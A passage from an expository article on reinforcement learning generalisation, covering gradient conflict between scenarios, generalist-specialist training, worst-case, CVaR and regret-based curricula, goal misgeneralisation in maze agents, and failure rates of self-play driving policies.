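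The average gradient is $(1.5,\,1)$. A step of size 0.1 in that direction changes the return on task 1 by about $0.1 \times (4 \times 1.5 + 1) = 0.7$ and the return on task 2 by about $0.1 \times (-1.5 + 1) = -0.05$. The average return rises by 0.325, so the update looks like progress even though task 2 got worse. If task 2 made up only 1% of episodes, a step of size 0.1 along the reweighted average gradient would lower its return by about 0.3.

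In this example, increasing only the second weight by 0.1 would raise both returns by 0.1. One remedy from multi-task learning removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The gradients then become $(2.5,\,2.5)$ and about $(-0.29,\,1.18)$. A step of size 0.1 along their average improves task 1 by about 0.63 and task 2 by about 0.07.

Gradients can therefore conflict even when one policy could do well on both tasks, for instance because the network has not yet learned to tell the tasks apart. Suppose the robot should turn left at blue walls and right at red walls. Until it distinguishes the colours, an update from a blue maze makes left turns more likely at red walls too. The conflict fades once the network responds to colour. With the two identical doors, the conflict never fades, because making the robot more likely to choose the left door helps in one scenario exactly as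 much as it hurts in the other. If the two scenarios are equally likely, their gradients always cancel.

Scenarios can also interfere through the *critic*, a second network that many algorithms train to predict the return so that they can reinforce actions that turn out better than predicted. Suppose the agent usually earns 10 on an easy level and 2 on a hard one, and a critic that cannot tell the levels apart predicts 6 for both. Almost every action on the easy level then seems better than expected, and almost every action on the hard level, including the good ones, seems worse.

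*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports a Procgen experiment in which a policy for each game trained on a fixed set of 200 levels, half from the easy setting and half from the hard one. With three alternatives to a single shared critic, average returns on those levels were 110%, 117% and 124% of the shared critic's. The size of the gain is uncertain because the standard deviations were 19 to 30 percentage points over ten training runs. Since the test used the training levels, the difference can't come from better generalisation to new ones. The result suggests that the shared critic was holding the policy back, although the experiment didn't measure conflict between the policy's own gradients.

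### Forgetting, ignoring and never getting started

A network can also lose one skill while learning another, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In the usual example, a network trains on one task and then on a second, and overwrites the weights the first task needed. Something similar can happen even when all the scenarios stay in the training set. As the maze robot improves, it spends more time in parts of the maze it rarely reached before, and experience from those parts comes to dominate its updates.

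The opposite problem is that an agent can learn to ignore information before it becomes useful. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) call this *catastrophic ignorance* in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*. They built a maze with one long corridor that split into five branches, each leading to a different goal. A number between 0 and 1 specified which goal the agent should reach. Early in training, the agent only needed to move right along the corridor, whatever the number was. It learned this quickly, then kept moving right after the junction and reached the middle goal every time. The agent needed much more training before it started to use the number.

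Some scenarios give the agent nothing to learn from. If reaching the goal requires choosing correctly among four options 20 times in a row, a random agent succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until the agent first succeeds, every episode has a return of zero, so the algorithm treats a nearly correct attempt the same as a useless one.

Cobbe and colleagues showed this in eight Procgen games by training PPO on a single difficult level from each, where a random agent would almost never get a reward. After 200 million steps, PPO still had a mean return of zero on all eight levels.

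Training on other scenarios can solve this problem. Procgen's Maze game generates mazes from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, so an agent that trains on all of them will find the cheese by chance in the small ones and can then apply what it learns to larger ones. In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels improved the agents' performance even on the levels they trained on. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the easier levels acting as a natural curriculum. Training a separate policy on each scenario can therefore make the hard ones unlearnable, even though it removes all interference between scenarios.

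### Using specialists to teach a generalist

Jia and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of training on everything and training on a few scenarios at a time. They first compared the two approaches on 256 levels of the Procgen games BigFish and StarPilot, training either one generalist on all the levels or a set of specialists on 4, 16 or 64 levels each. The total amount of experience was the same in every case. The generalist learned faster at first but then stopped improving, while specialists with fewer levels reached higher returns.

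When the generalist plateaued, its performance varied across levels. In BigFish, it did well on most levels but improved slowly or not at all on the rest. The pattern was the same in most of the games studied, except Plunder, where the generalist struggled on most levels.

Their method, *generalist-specialist learning*, works as follows:

1. Train one generalist on all the levels until its average return stops improving.
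2. Find the levels where it does worst, and divide them among specialists. In most of the Procgen games, 75 specialists each got four of the 300 worst levels.
3. Start each specialist as a copy of the generalist, and train it only on its own levels.
4. Record successful runs by the specialists on their levels, and by the generalist on the others.
5. Resume training the generalist on all levels, with an extra incentive to choose the actions in those recordings.

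In the five-branch maze, each specialist has only one goal, so it can ignore the number. The generalist learns how to reach each goal from the specialists' recordings, which leaves it the easier job of learning which number goes with which branch.

For the main test, Jia and colleagues chose the seven Procgen games on which PPO was furthest from a perfect score. They trained on 1,024 levels of each game and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives average returns over five runs, and the comparison accounts for the specialists' experience.

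| Game | PPO, training levels | With specialists, training levels | PPO, unseen levels | With specialists, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 24.6 | 31.1 | 24.3 | 30.0 |
| BossFight | 8.6 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| Chaser | 8.5 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Dodgeball | 13.7 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
| FruitBot | 30.1 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| Plunder | 10.5 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| StarPilot | 39.4 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 48.7 |

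The average return rose in every game, by 5% to 38% on unseen levels. On the BigFish training levels, PPO had plateaued at 24.6, but with the specialists' help, training found a single policy that scored 31.1. The plateau was therefore at least partly a failure of training. Jia and colleagues did not measure conflict between gradients, so we can't tell how much of the plateau came from conflict, forgetting or ignored information.

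The gains were smaller with PPG, a stronger training algorithm than PPO. The return on training levels rose from 29.4 to 33.5 in BigFish and from 11.3 to 11.9 in BossFight. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rate with PPO rose from 58% to 78% when one policy had to learn 10 skills, and from 31% to 44% with 50 skills. In a task where a two-armed robot pushes chairs, the improvement was much smaller than the variation in the results, so it may be due to chance.

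Specialists that started before the generalist's plateau needed more experience to do equally well, and specialists that started from scratch did worse still. A possible reason is that the generalist had already learned what the levels have in common, such as how to approach a chair before pushing it. When the generalist only imitated the specialists' recordings, its return on unseen BigFish levels was 22.1, below PPO's 24.3. Jia and colleagues suggest that specialists may act differently in similar states, which makes their recordings hard to imitate. In the successful version, the generalist kept practising in the game while it learned from the recordings.

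Even with this help, the generalists did not solve every level. In Plunder, the generalist reached a return of 13.4 out of a possible 30 on its training levels, and in BigFish it reached 31.1 out of 40. The specialists' recordings also lack any behaviour that the specialists never needed. For example, a specialist that has memorized its four mazes can solve them without reading a floor plan, so its recordings won't teach a generalist to read one in an unfamiliar building.

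### How Procgen agents do on unseen levels

In Jia and colleagues' experiment, PPO trained on 1,024 levels earned only slightly lower returns on unseen levels than on training levels, and most of its shortfall was already present in training. With fewer training levels, this generalisation gap makes up a much larger part of the shortfall.

Cobbe and colleagues measured this by training PPO for 200 million steps on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and testing it on other levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game. The gap between training and test performance shrank as the number of training levels grew, but some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close it. A person would probably not need to play thousands of levels of one of these games before coping with a new level.

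In another experiment, agents played a fixed sequence of levels and reached the next level only by completing the current one. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing useful about the game.

More recent work usually follows the 200-level protocol, with levels from the easy setting. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, reported these scores on unseen levels:

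| Summary over the games | PPO | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The scores are normalised so that 0 is roughly the return of an agent that can't see the screen and 1 is roughly the highest possible return. In the Maze game, those returns are 5 and 10, so a score of 0.40 would mean an average return of 7, or about 70% of mazes solved. An agent that can't see the screen already solves about half. An overall mean of 0.40 is therefore far from solving every level.

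Chen and colleagues compared their method only with PPO, so these figures do not show how it ranks among recent methods. The method improved most on games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult, which Chen and colleagues attribute to sparse rewards and the long action sequences these games require.

In Heist, the player collects coloured keys in a maze to open locks and reach a gem. After 8 million training steps, Keshari's agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels, no better than a random player's 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised their return on the 200 training levels to 6.94, about twice a random player's return there, but did not improve their return on unseen levels. Keshari used a single training algorithm and a modest computing budget, so other agents may do better.

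## Does training on the hardest scenarios help?

In some experiments, extra practice on the scenarios an agent handles worst improved its worst results with little or no drop in its average, but in others it made both worse. The outcome depends largely on how the training program measures difficulty.

### Four objectives

As before, $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $\theta$, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that scenario. The guarantees below hold only if training reaches the optimum.

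| Objective | What training optimises | What the optimal policy guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}[V(\pi,\theta)]$ | The highest mean return, for this mix of scenarios |
| Worst case | $\max_\pi \min_\theta V(\pi,\theta)$ | The highest possible minimum return |
| CVaR | $\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V(\pi,\theta)]$ | The highest mean return over the worst $\alpha$ per cent |
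| Regret | $\min_\pi \max_\theta [V(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)]$ | The smallest possible shortfall in the scenario with the largest shortfall |

In this invented example, a designer has four policies to choose from, and a different one scores best under each objective. Common mazes make up 94% of the distribution, awkward mazes 5% and nearly hopeless mazes 1%. Their best possible returns are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.20, respectively.

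| | Best on average | Best worst case | Best CVaR at 5% | Smallest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in common mazes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Return in awkward mazes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Return in nearly hopeless mazes (the worst case) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| **CVaR at 5%** | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| **Largest regret** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

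Training for average reward neglects the awkward mazes because they are only 5% of the total. Researchers call this training *domain randomisation* when the scenarios are random.

The worst-case policy scores 0.10 higher than the policy with the smallest regret in the nearly hopeless mazes, but 0.40 lower in the common ones. If some mazes were unsolvable, a program that searches for the lowest return would train the agent mostly on those, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Rutherford and colleagues say that worst-case methods often have this problem.

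The CVaR objective is less extreme and also gives some protection if the mix of scenarios changes. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the average return stays at or above the CVaR under any new mix in which no scenario is more than 20 times as common as before. For the robot that fails on wet floors, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.4% or lower, because wet floors were 250 times as common in the building as in the test.

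The disadvantage is that the agent learns from only a small part of its experience. Training on the worst 5% of a batch of 256 episodes uses only about 13 of them. If the agent fails in more than 5% of scenarios, those 13 may all be failures, with no success to reinforce. Rajeswaran and colleagues' algorithm discards episodes in this way, which may partly explain why Packer and colleagues could not get it to work with A2C on most of their tasks. A designer can waste less data by sampling hard scenarios more often and weighting the episodes to correct for this, as in importance sampling, but then has to know which scenarios are hard.

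Regret avoids the problem of unsolvable mazes, but calculating it requires the best possible return in each scenario, which is usually unknown during training.

### Worst-case training for simulated robots

Unsolvable scenarios are less of a problem when the scenarios are physical settings, such as a robot's weight or the ground's friction. Even then, the worst setting is hard to find. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the main difficulty of worst-case training.

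M2TD3 gives the critic the physical settings as an extra input, so that it can predict the return for any combination of them. The program then adjusts the settings to lower the predicted return while it adjusts the policy to raise it. A search like this can get stuck on one bad case, such as low friction, and produce a policy that keeps the robot upright on ice but lets it fall when its torso is heavy.

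M2TD3 therefore keeps several candidates for the worst setting and trains the policy against whichever currently has the lowest predicted return. It replaces a candidate that gets too close to another or is rarely the worst. The agent also has to keep training in other settings, because the critic can't identify the worst one if its predictions for the others are poor.

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared this method with four others on five simulated robots. They varied three physical settings per robot. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in two dimensions, these were friction, torso mass and back-thigh mass. After five million training steps, they tested each policy on an evenly spaced grid of settings. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the score of TD3 trained only with the standard settings and 1 is the score of M2TD3.

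| Method | Training | Worst setting | Average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Standard settings only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | Random settings in each episode | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | Settings with the lowest predicted return | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | An adversary applies forces to the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | An adversary interferes with the agent's actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

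M2TD3 had the best worst-case score overall, and it also beat TD3 on average. But random variation raised the average by 68% more than M2TD3 did, so protecting against the worst setting meant giving up some average performance.

RARL, which also trains for the worst case, often scored lower than training with random variation, even in the worst setting. In the results table, it scored lower on HalfCheetah (0.13 to 1.07), the one-legged Hopper (0.50 to 0.86) and the two-legged Walker (0.12 to 0.57). It scored higher on the four-legged Ant and on a humanoid that has to stand up. The paper's discussion swaps these two groups of robots. On the three robots where RARL scored lower, its average score was also below that of TD3, which trained without variation.

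The result for HalfCheetah is fairly clear, but on some robots the scores varied too much to rank the methods firmly. On the humanoid task, M2TD3's worst-case score of 1.00 had a spread of 3.32 over ten training runs. Zouitine and colleagues also point out that RARL and NR-MDP trained against different sets of disturbances. Training against an adversary that pushes a robot's foot may be poor preparation for a test that changes the robot's weight.

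HalfCheetah was also the only robot on which random variation slightly beat M2TD3 in the worst setting, though the difference was not statistically significant. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is stable enough not to need especially cautious training.

### Minimax regret as a game

Regret-based training is usually set up as a game. A *teacher* program chooses scenarios where the *student*, the agent in training, has high regret, and the student tries to increase its return in them. Researchers call this approach *unsupervised environment design*.

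Dennis and colleagues' theorem guarantees success in every solvable scenario only if a universal solver exists and training finds the minimax-regret policy, the one with the smallest maximum regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states that the student provably follows a minimax-regret policy if training reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a point where neither player in the training game can do better by changing its strategy alone. Two neural networks in training are not guaranteed to reach one.

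In the example of the two identical doors, if the student opens the left door with probability $q$, its regret is $q$ when the goal is on the right and $1-q$ when the goal is on the left. When $q$ is above 0.5, the teacher puts the goal on the right. The student then learns to go right, the teacher switches to the left, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. At the equilibrium, each chooses left and right equally often. If training stops when $q$ is 0.9, the student's largest regret is 90 percentage points, although it could reduce that to 50 by opening each door equally often.

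Reaching the equilibrium may not be enough either. No policy can get its regret at the doors below 50 points, so a student that falls 40 points short in every other maze still has the smallest possible maximum regret. A teacher that selects only for the largest regret will keep showing that student the doors. This does not contradict the theorem, because no policy can solve both door scenarios. Rutherford and colleagues cite earlier work in which training stagnated because even exact regret did not always match what an agent could learn.

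In practice, the teacher has to estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent alongside the student and used the difference between their returns. A more common approach is *prioritised level replay*, or PLR, which generates random scenarios, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the student on them repeatedly. A variant called ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored scenarios. Both usually rely on one of two estimates:

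- *Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the scenario and subtracts the return that the critic predicts, averaged over the steps of an episode.
- *Positive value loss* measures how much better the agent does than the critic predicts, averaged over the steps, and counts a worse result as zero.

Both can go wrong when the critic is inaccurate. Suppose the robot always solves a maze and gets a return of 1, but the critic still predicts 0.5. Maximum Monte Carlo gives this maze a score of 0.5, although the true regret is zero. A maze the robot has never solved has a highest return of 0, so its score can't be positive unless the critic predicts a negative return. A program that trains on the highest-scoring mazes would then choose the one the robot has already mastered.

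### Choosing scenarios the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues tested what these estimates measure in JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots navigate with laser readings. They collected 2,500 scenarios spread evenly over success rates from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with the agent's success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn from a scenario. Positive value loss correlated weakly with how much the agent could learn, but it was so noisy that solved scenarios often got high priority too. The researchers suspect that the critic predicts returns badly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

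They define the *learnability* of a scenario as $p(1-p)$, the measure of inconsistency described earlier, where $p$ is the agent's current success rate. The first factor is the chance of a successful attempt from which the agent can learn, and the second is the most its success rate can still improve. Their method, *Sampling for Learnability*, works as follows with its default settings:

1. Generate 5,000 random scenarios and run the agent in each for 2,000 steps.
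2. Calculate $p(1-p)$ for each scenario and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores.
3. Update the policy 50 times. For each update, take half of the scenarios from the 1,000 and generate the other half at random.
4. Discard the 1,000 and start again with the improved agent.

The test was the CVaR procedure described earlier, which runs each policy on 10,000 random solvable scenarios and then reruns it on the ones where it did worst. The worst scenarios are picked separately for each policy, so the test does not depend on anyone's idea of a difficult maze.

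In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates over the 10,000 scenarios. On the worst few per cent of scenarios, Sampling for Learnability did better than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL, and this advantage held across a wide range of percentage cutoffs. The extra runs in step 1 take time, so the researchers gave Sampling for Learnability fewer policy updates to match ACCEL's total computing time.

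In Minigrid, a simple maze environment, most methods did about equally well on a set of human-designed mazes, but Sampling for Learnability was clearly better on the percentage of mazes with the worst results. It also did better than PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid, where both the rules of the task and the layout change. With four robots in JaxNav, Sampling for Learnability beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation, while neither PLR nor ACCEL beat domain randomisation.

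Rutherford and colleagues also tried a score of $1-p$, restricted to solvable scenarios. This score is close to true regret, and it was the only alternative that matched their method on both the worst percentage and the hand-designed mazes. Without the restriction it did poorly, because unsolvable scenarios got the highest scores. So it seems that regret is a good guide in this task and the problem is in how it is estimated.

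The rerun in the test removes one bias but leaves a smaller one. With only ten episodes per scenario, the test misses some of the truly worst scenarios by chance and selects better ones instead, so the final figure tends to be slightly too high. The random sample of 10,000 scenarios can also miss rare types.

### What the learnability score neglects

A scenario that the agent solves half the time has a learnability of 0.25. At a success rate of 90% the score is 0.09, and at 99% it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the maximum. Step 2 keeps only the highest scores, so it drops a scenario at 99% if at least 1,000 of the 5,000 have success rates between 1% and 99%. The estimated score for such a scenario may even be zero, because an agent that attempts it 20 times has an 82% chance of never failing.

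This makes sense if the goal is to raise the average success rate, because a scenario the agent solves 99% of the time has only one percentage point left to gain. But if a failure is a serious crash, the remaining 1% may matter most. Nearly mastered scenarios still appear in the random half of each update, but only as often as in ordinary training. Sampling for Learnability is therefore suited to scenarios the agent often fails, rather than to rare failures spread over scenarios it usually solves.

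Scenarios that the agent never solves also score zero, even if they are solvable. The agent can start to learn them only if progress on other scenarios or a lucky attempt raises its success rate above zero. The method requires each run to clearly succeed or fail, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in environments without randomness. They suggest using the variance of the returns in other cases. A scenario in which the agent usually does well but occasionally suffers a very large loss would then get a high score, provided the loss occurs during the runs in step 1.

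### Rare scenarios that reveal the wrong goal

Sometimes a rare scenario matters because it shows what the agent has learned to pursue. Suppose a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates skilfully to the corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

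*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this can happen. A maze is *revealing* if going to the corner is a poor way to reach the cheese in that maze, and $\alpha$ is now the share of revealing mazes in training. With returns between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner falls at most $\alpha$ short of the best possible average. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of that average, the corner-seeking policy is good enough whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, if 0.1% of training mazes are revealing and training is accurate to 0.01, average reward can't rule this policy out.

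They also prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mix of the same mazes. A corner-seeking policy has high regret in the revealing mazes, so a teacher that maximises regret would choose them however rare they were. The result assumes the agent can see the whole maze. If it can't, the guarantee is weaker because some regret may be unavoidable, as with the two doors. The proof also assumes the reward is correct in the revealing mazes, which may be hard for a designer to ensure in situations that rarely arise.

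In the experiments, revealing mazes made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training distribution. The researchers then tested the agents only on revealing mazes, in three tasks:

| Task | Correct goal | Wrong goal | Share of revealing mazes at which domain randomisation worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
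| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below those shares, agents trained with domain randomisation generally pursued the wrong goal. They still got high returns in ordinary mazes, so a test on the training distribution would have shown little sign of the problem.

Regret-based training often worked with far fewer revealing mazes. In the corner task, all versions of PLR and ACCEL learned the intended goal when 1% of mazes were revealing, and some learned it with even fewer. The best combination was ACCEL given the exact highest possible return, which the researchers calculated for each maze. It performed well in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 mazes was revealing. Once the program finds a revealing maze, it can store the maze, train on it repeatedly and edit it to create similar ones.

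With a practical estimate of regret, the results were less consistent. The researchers took the highest return achieved so far in a maze as the best possible return. In the keys and chests task, this made ACCEL worse than domain randomisation. Ordinary mazes had three keys and ten chests, while revealing mazes had ten keys and three chests. An agent rarely gets a high return in a revealing maze by chance, so the estimated best return was too low and the maze seemed to offer little room for improvement.

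PLR can't store mazes that it never generates, so it failed when revealing mazes were too rare. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL could keep the policy from learning the wrong goal even when the original distribution contained no revealing mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test Sampling for Learnability. It might help if the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by accident. But if the mouse always goes to the corner instead, its success rate $p$ is zero in the mazes that would reveal the wrong goal, and the method gives those mazes a score of zero. Worst-case training is not a reliable substitute for regret either. In a further analysis, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that it can also produce the wrong goal if some mazes offer only low returns to any policy.

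### Finding rare skills in 2026

More recent work has used the learnability score in other settings, such as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses it to select scenarios. But Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a case where it works poorly. They added a key and a locked door to Minigrid. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both because the door doesn't block the way to the goal. They tested the agent on mazes where it has to fetch the key first, which make up a small share of random mazes.

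Sampling for Learnability did poorly on this test, and PLR with either of the usual regret estimates did extremely poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome of an episode may contain too little information. A locked maze that the agent solves 5% of the time has a learnability of only 0.0475, so it ranks far below a maze without a locked door that the agent solves half the time.

The new estimate, *maximised negative advantage*, is based on points in an episode where the agent's prospects got worse. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start. The prediction rises to 0.9 when the agent finds the key and reaches the door, but the agent then wanders off and fails. If nothing in the maze is random and the predictions are correct, some policy can repeat the good part and expect about 0.9 (ignoring discounting), so the regret is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The program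 averages a similar comparison over the whole episode and sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the maze, in case it is unsolvable.

With this estimate, PLR became the best of the methods that choose among randomly generated mazes. A second new method did better still. It trains a teacher network to build the maze as the agent explores it, so the teacher can learn which parts caused trouble. The method's advantage grew when the training mazes increased from 13×13 to 17×17 and 21×21 squares, where random generation was less likely to produce useful examples. But training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

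### When the agent stops learning from hard scenarios

Choosing scenarios well helps only if the agent can still learn from them. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studies why agents often stop improving well before they reach the best possible return. PPO collects a batch of episodes, updates the policy and repeats. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of how to improve. If the policy changes too much after each batch, it jumps around near a good solution without settling on it.

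They tested this explanation by training one policy to control 512 differently shaped robots. After its success rate stopped rising, they limited how much each update could change the policy, and it immediately started to improve again. The network could therefore still learn, and the training scenarios were still useful.

Running more copies of the environment in parallel reduces noise and makes the policy change more gradually. In Kinetix, which generates varied two-dimensional physics tasks, standard setups stopped improving after fewer than ten billion steps, while training with more than a million parallel environments kept improving performance up to one trillion steps.

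*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem in the same simulator. In the most complex Kinetix tasks, PLR kept prioritizing scenarios with low learnability, while the agent's success rate remained low. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, and its critic got worse at ranking situations by the return they would lead to. PLR calculates its priorities from the critic's predictions, so a worsening critic can also affect which scenarios the agent trains on next.

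The researchers made two changes to the learning algorithm without changing the rules for choosing scenarios. They kept the network's weights within fixed limits and had the critic predict probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number. With two billion training steps in each case, the changes improved success rates and returns for PLR, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability. Domain randomisation improved too, so the benefit did not depend on training with hard scenarios. These results are averages from one simulator and one training algorithm, and they don't measure how performance changed on the worst few per cent of scenarios.

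When Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended PLR training on the simplest tasks from two to five billion steps, the original agent's return declined, while the modified agent's kept rising. In their experiments, running more environments in parallel helped up to 2,048, with little further gain at 4,096. Beukman and colleagues found benefits with a million parallel environments, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed, so more parallel environments meant fewer updates, whereas Beukman and colleagues trained for up to 500 times as many steps. Beukman and colleagues also found that the best size for each policy change gets smaller as total training increases.

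## How close do driving policies come to solving a whole benchmark?

Driving is perhaps the fullest test of whether one policy can handle thousands of real-life scenarios. In 2025, two research groups reported driving policies that almost never failed in simulation. Later tests showed that the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure and on what controls the other cars.

### Learning to drive in nine-second scenes

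*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic in American cities. The simulator places each car where it was at the start of a recording and makes the place where it ended up its goal. The car has 91 steps of a tenth of a second to get within two metres of that goal. The human drivers managed this, so the researchers assume that a good policy could too.

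One small network controls all the cars in a scene, up to 64, and PPO trains it on their combined experience. For each car, the network receives information about the road and the other vehicles within 50 metres, but not where those vehicles are going, and it has no memory. The simulation leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

A car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. It keeps driving after a collision, so a car that hits another one once and then arrives gets a return of 0.25 (ignoring discounting), while a car that waits for a safe gap and runs out of time gets 0. When time is short, the reward therefore favours a certain collision over a late arrival.

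*GPUDrive* (2024), which introduced the simulator, reported agents that reached 95% of their goals on a subset of scenes. The new policy did much better after about a day of training on a single graphics processor. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the cars in a scene, averaged over 10,000 scenes.

| Outcome | Training scenes | Unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
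| Collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Left the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Missed the goal without colliding or leaving the road | 0.13% | 0.14% |

The generalisation gap between training and unseen scenes is tiny, and it was not significant once the policy had trained on at least 10,000 scenes. Some Procgen games also needed 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

These averages include many cars that start next to their goals and only have to stay there. Without them, the policy reached 99.40% of goals, with 0.5% of cars colliding and 0.6% leaving the road.

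A car can also reach its goal without driving safely. On unseen scenes, 0.19% of cars missed their goals, 0.14% without colliding or leaving the road and 0.05% with such an accident. About nine in ten of the cars that had an accident went on to reach their goals, and the 99.81% success rate includes them.

### How small failure rates add up

Cornelisse and colleagues count a scene as solved only if every car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. By this standard, the policy failed on 8.95% of the unseen scenes. The paper gives two slightly different counts of failed scenes, 896 in its error analysis and 862 in its discussion of limitations.

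A failure rate below 1% per car can easily produce a failure rate of 9% per scene. If each of $n$ cars fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in the scene is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The collision and off-road rates add up to a failure rate per car of $p$ = 0.75%. At that rate, 8.6% of scenes with 12 cars contain a failure, as do 20% of scenes with 30 cars. For 99% of scenes with 12 cars to be free of failures, the rate per car would have to fall to about 0.08%, a ninth of its current value.

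Real failures are not independent, because a collision often involves two cars in the same scene, so the share of failed scenes is smaller than the formula predicts. But the example fits the researchers' finding that in most failed scenes, only a small share of the cars failed.

Failures also add up over time. A collision rate of 0.5% per nine seconds means one collision every 30 minutes, the rate Cornelisse and colleagues give for their agents. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 25 kilometres in that time. They cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, about a thousand times as far. The comparison is rough because the simulator counts any contact between two cars as a collision.

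Because the policy samples its actions from the network's probabilities, it may have failed some of the 896 scenes by chance. As with the mazes, only repeated runs would show which scenes it always fails.

### Roundabouts, crowded junctions and goals behind the car

The researchers looked at the worst 0.5% of scenes for each kind of failure. Cars tended to leave the road where the layout was unusual or tight, as in roundabouts, parking lots and narrow lane entrances, and large vehicles had the most trouble. Collisions were common at intersections, on fast highways and in crowded scenes where one car has to yield to another. Distant goals also caused accidents, because cars tried to squeeze through gaps to arrive in time, as the reward encourages.

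To test a rarer situation, the researchers took 13 test scenes with 27 cars and moved each car's goal behind it. The policy had reached every goal in the original scenes but reached only 53.5% in the altered ones, and most of the cars that failed simply did not arrive. With so few scenes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 74%, but even 74% is well below the original 100%.

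Only 0.73% of the cars in the training data made a U-turn and 1.13% drove in reverse, mostly to pull out of a parking space, so the policy had little practice at either manoeuvre. A policy could fail at both every time and still reach about 98% of its goals.

After another 15 minutes of training on the 13 altered scenes, the policy reached every goal in them. This shows that the network can learn to turn around, but it does not test generalisation, because the researchers trained and tested on the same scenes. A better test would put goals behind the cars in new scenes and rerun the original 10,000 scenes to check whether the policy had forgotten anything.

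### One policy for three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained at a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 copies of the environment in parallel. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, and used no recordings of human drivers.

Again a single network controls everyone in the scene, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. But each agent has its own reward weights, which the network receives as an input. Some agents lose a lot of reward for running a red light and others hardly any, and a few will drive against traffic. An agent can't see anyone else's weights, so it has to learn to cope with drivers it can't predict.

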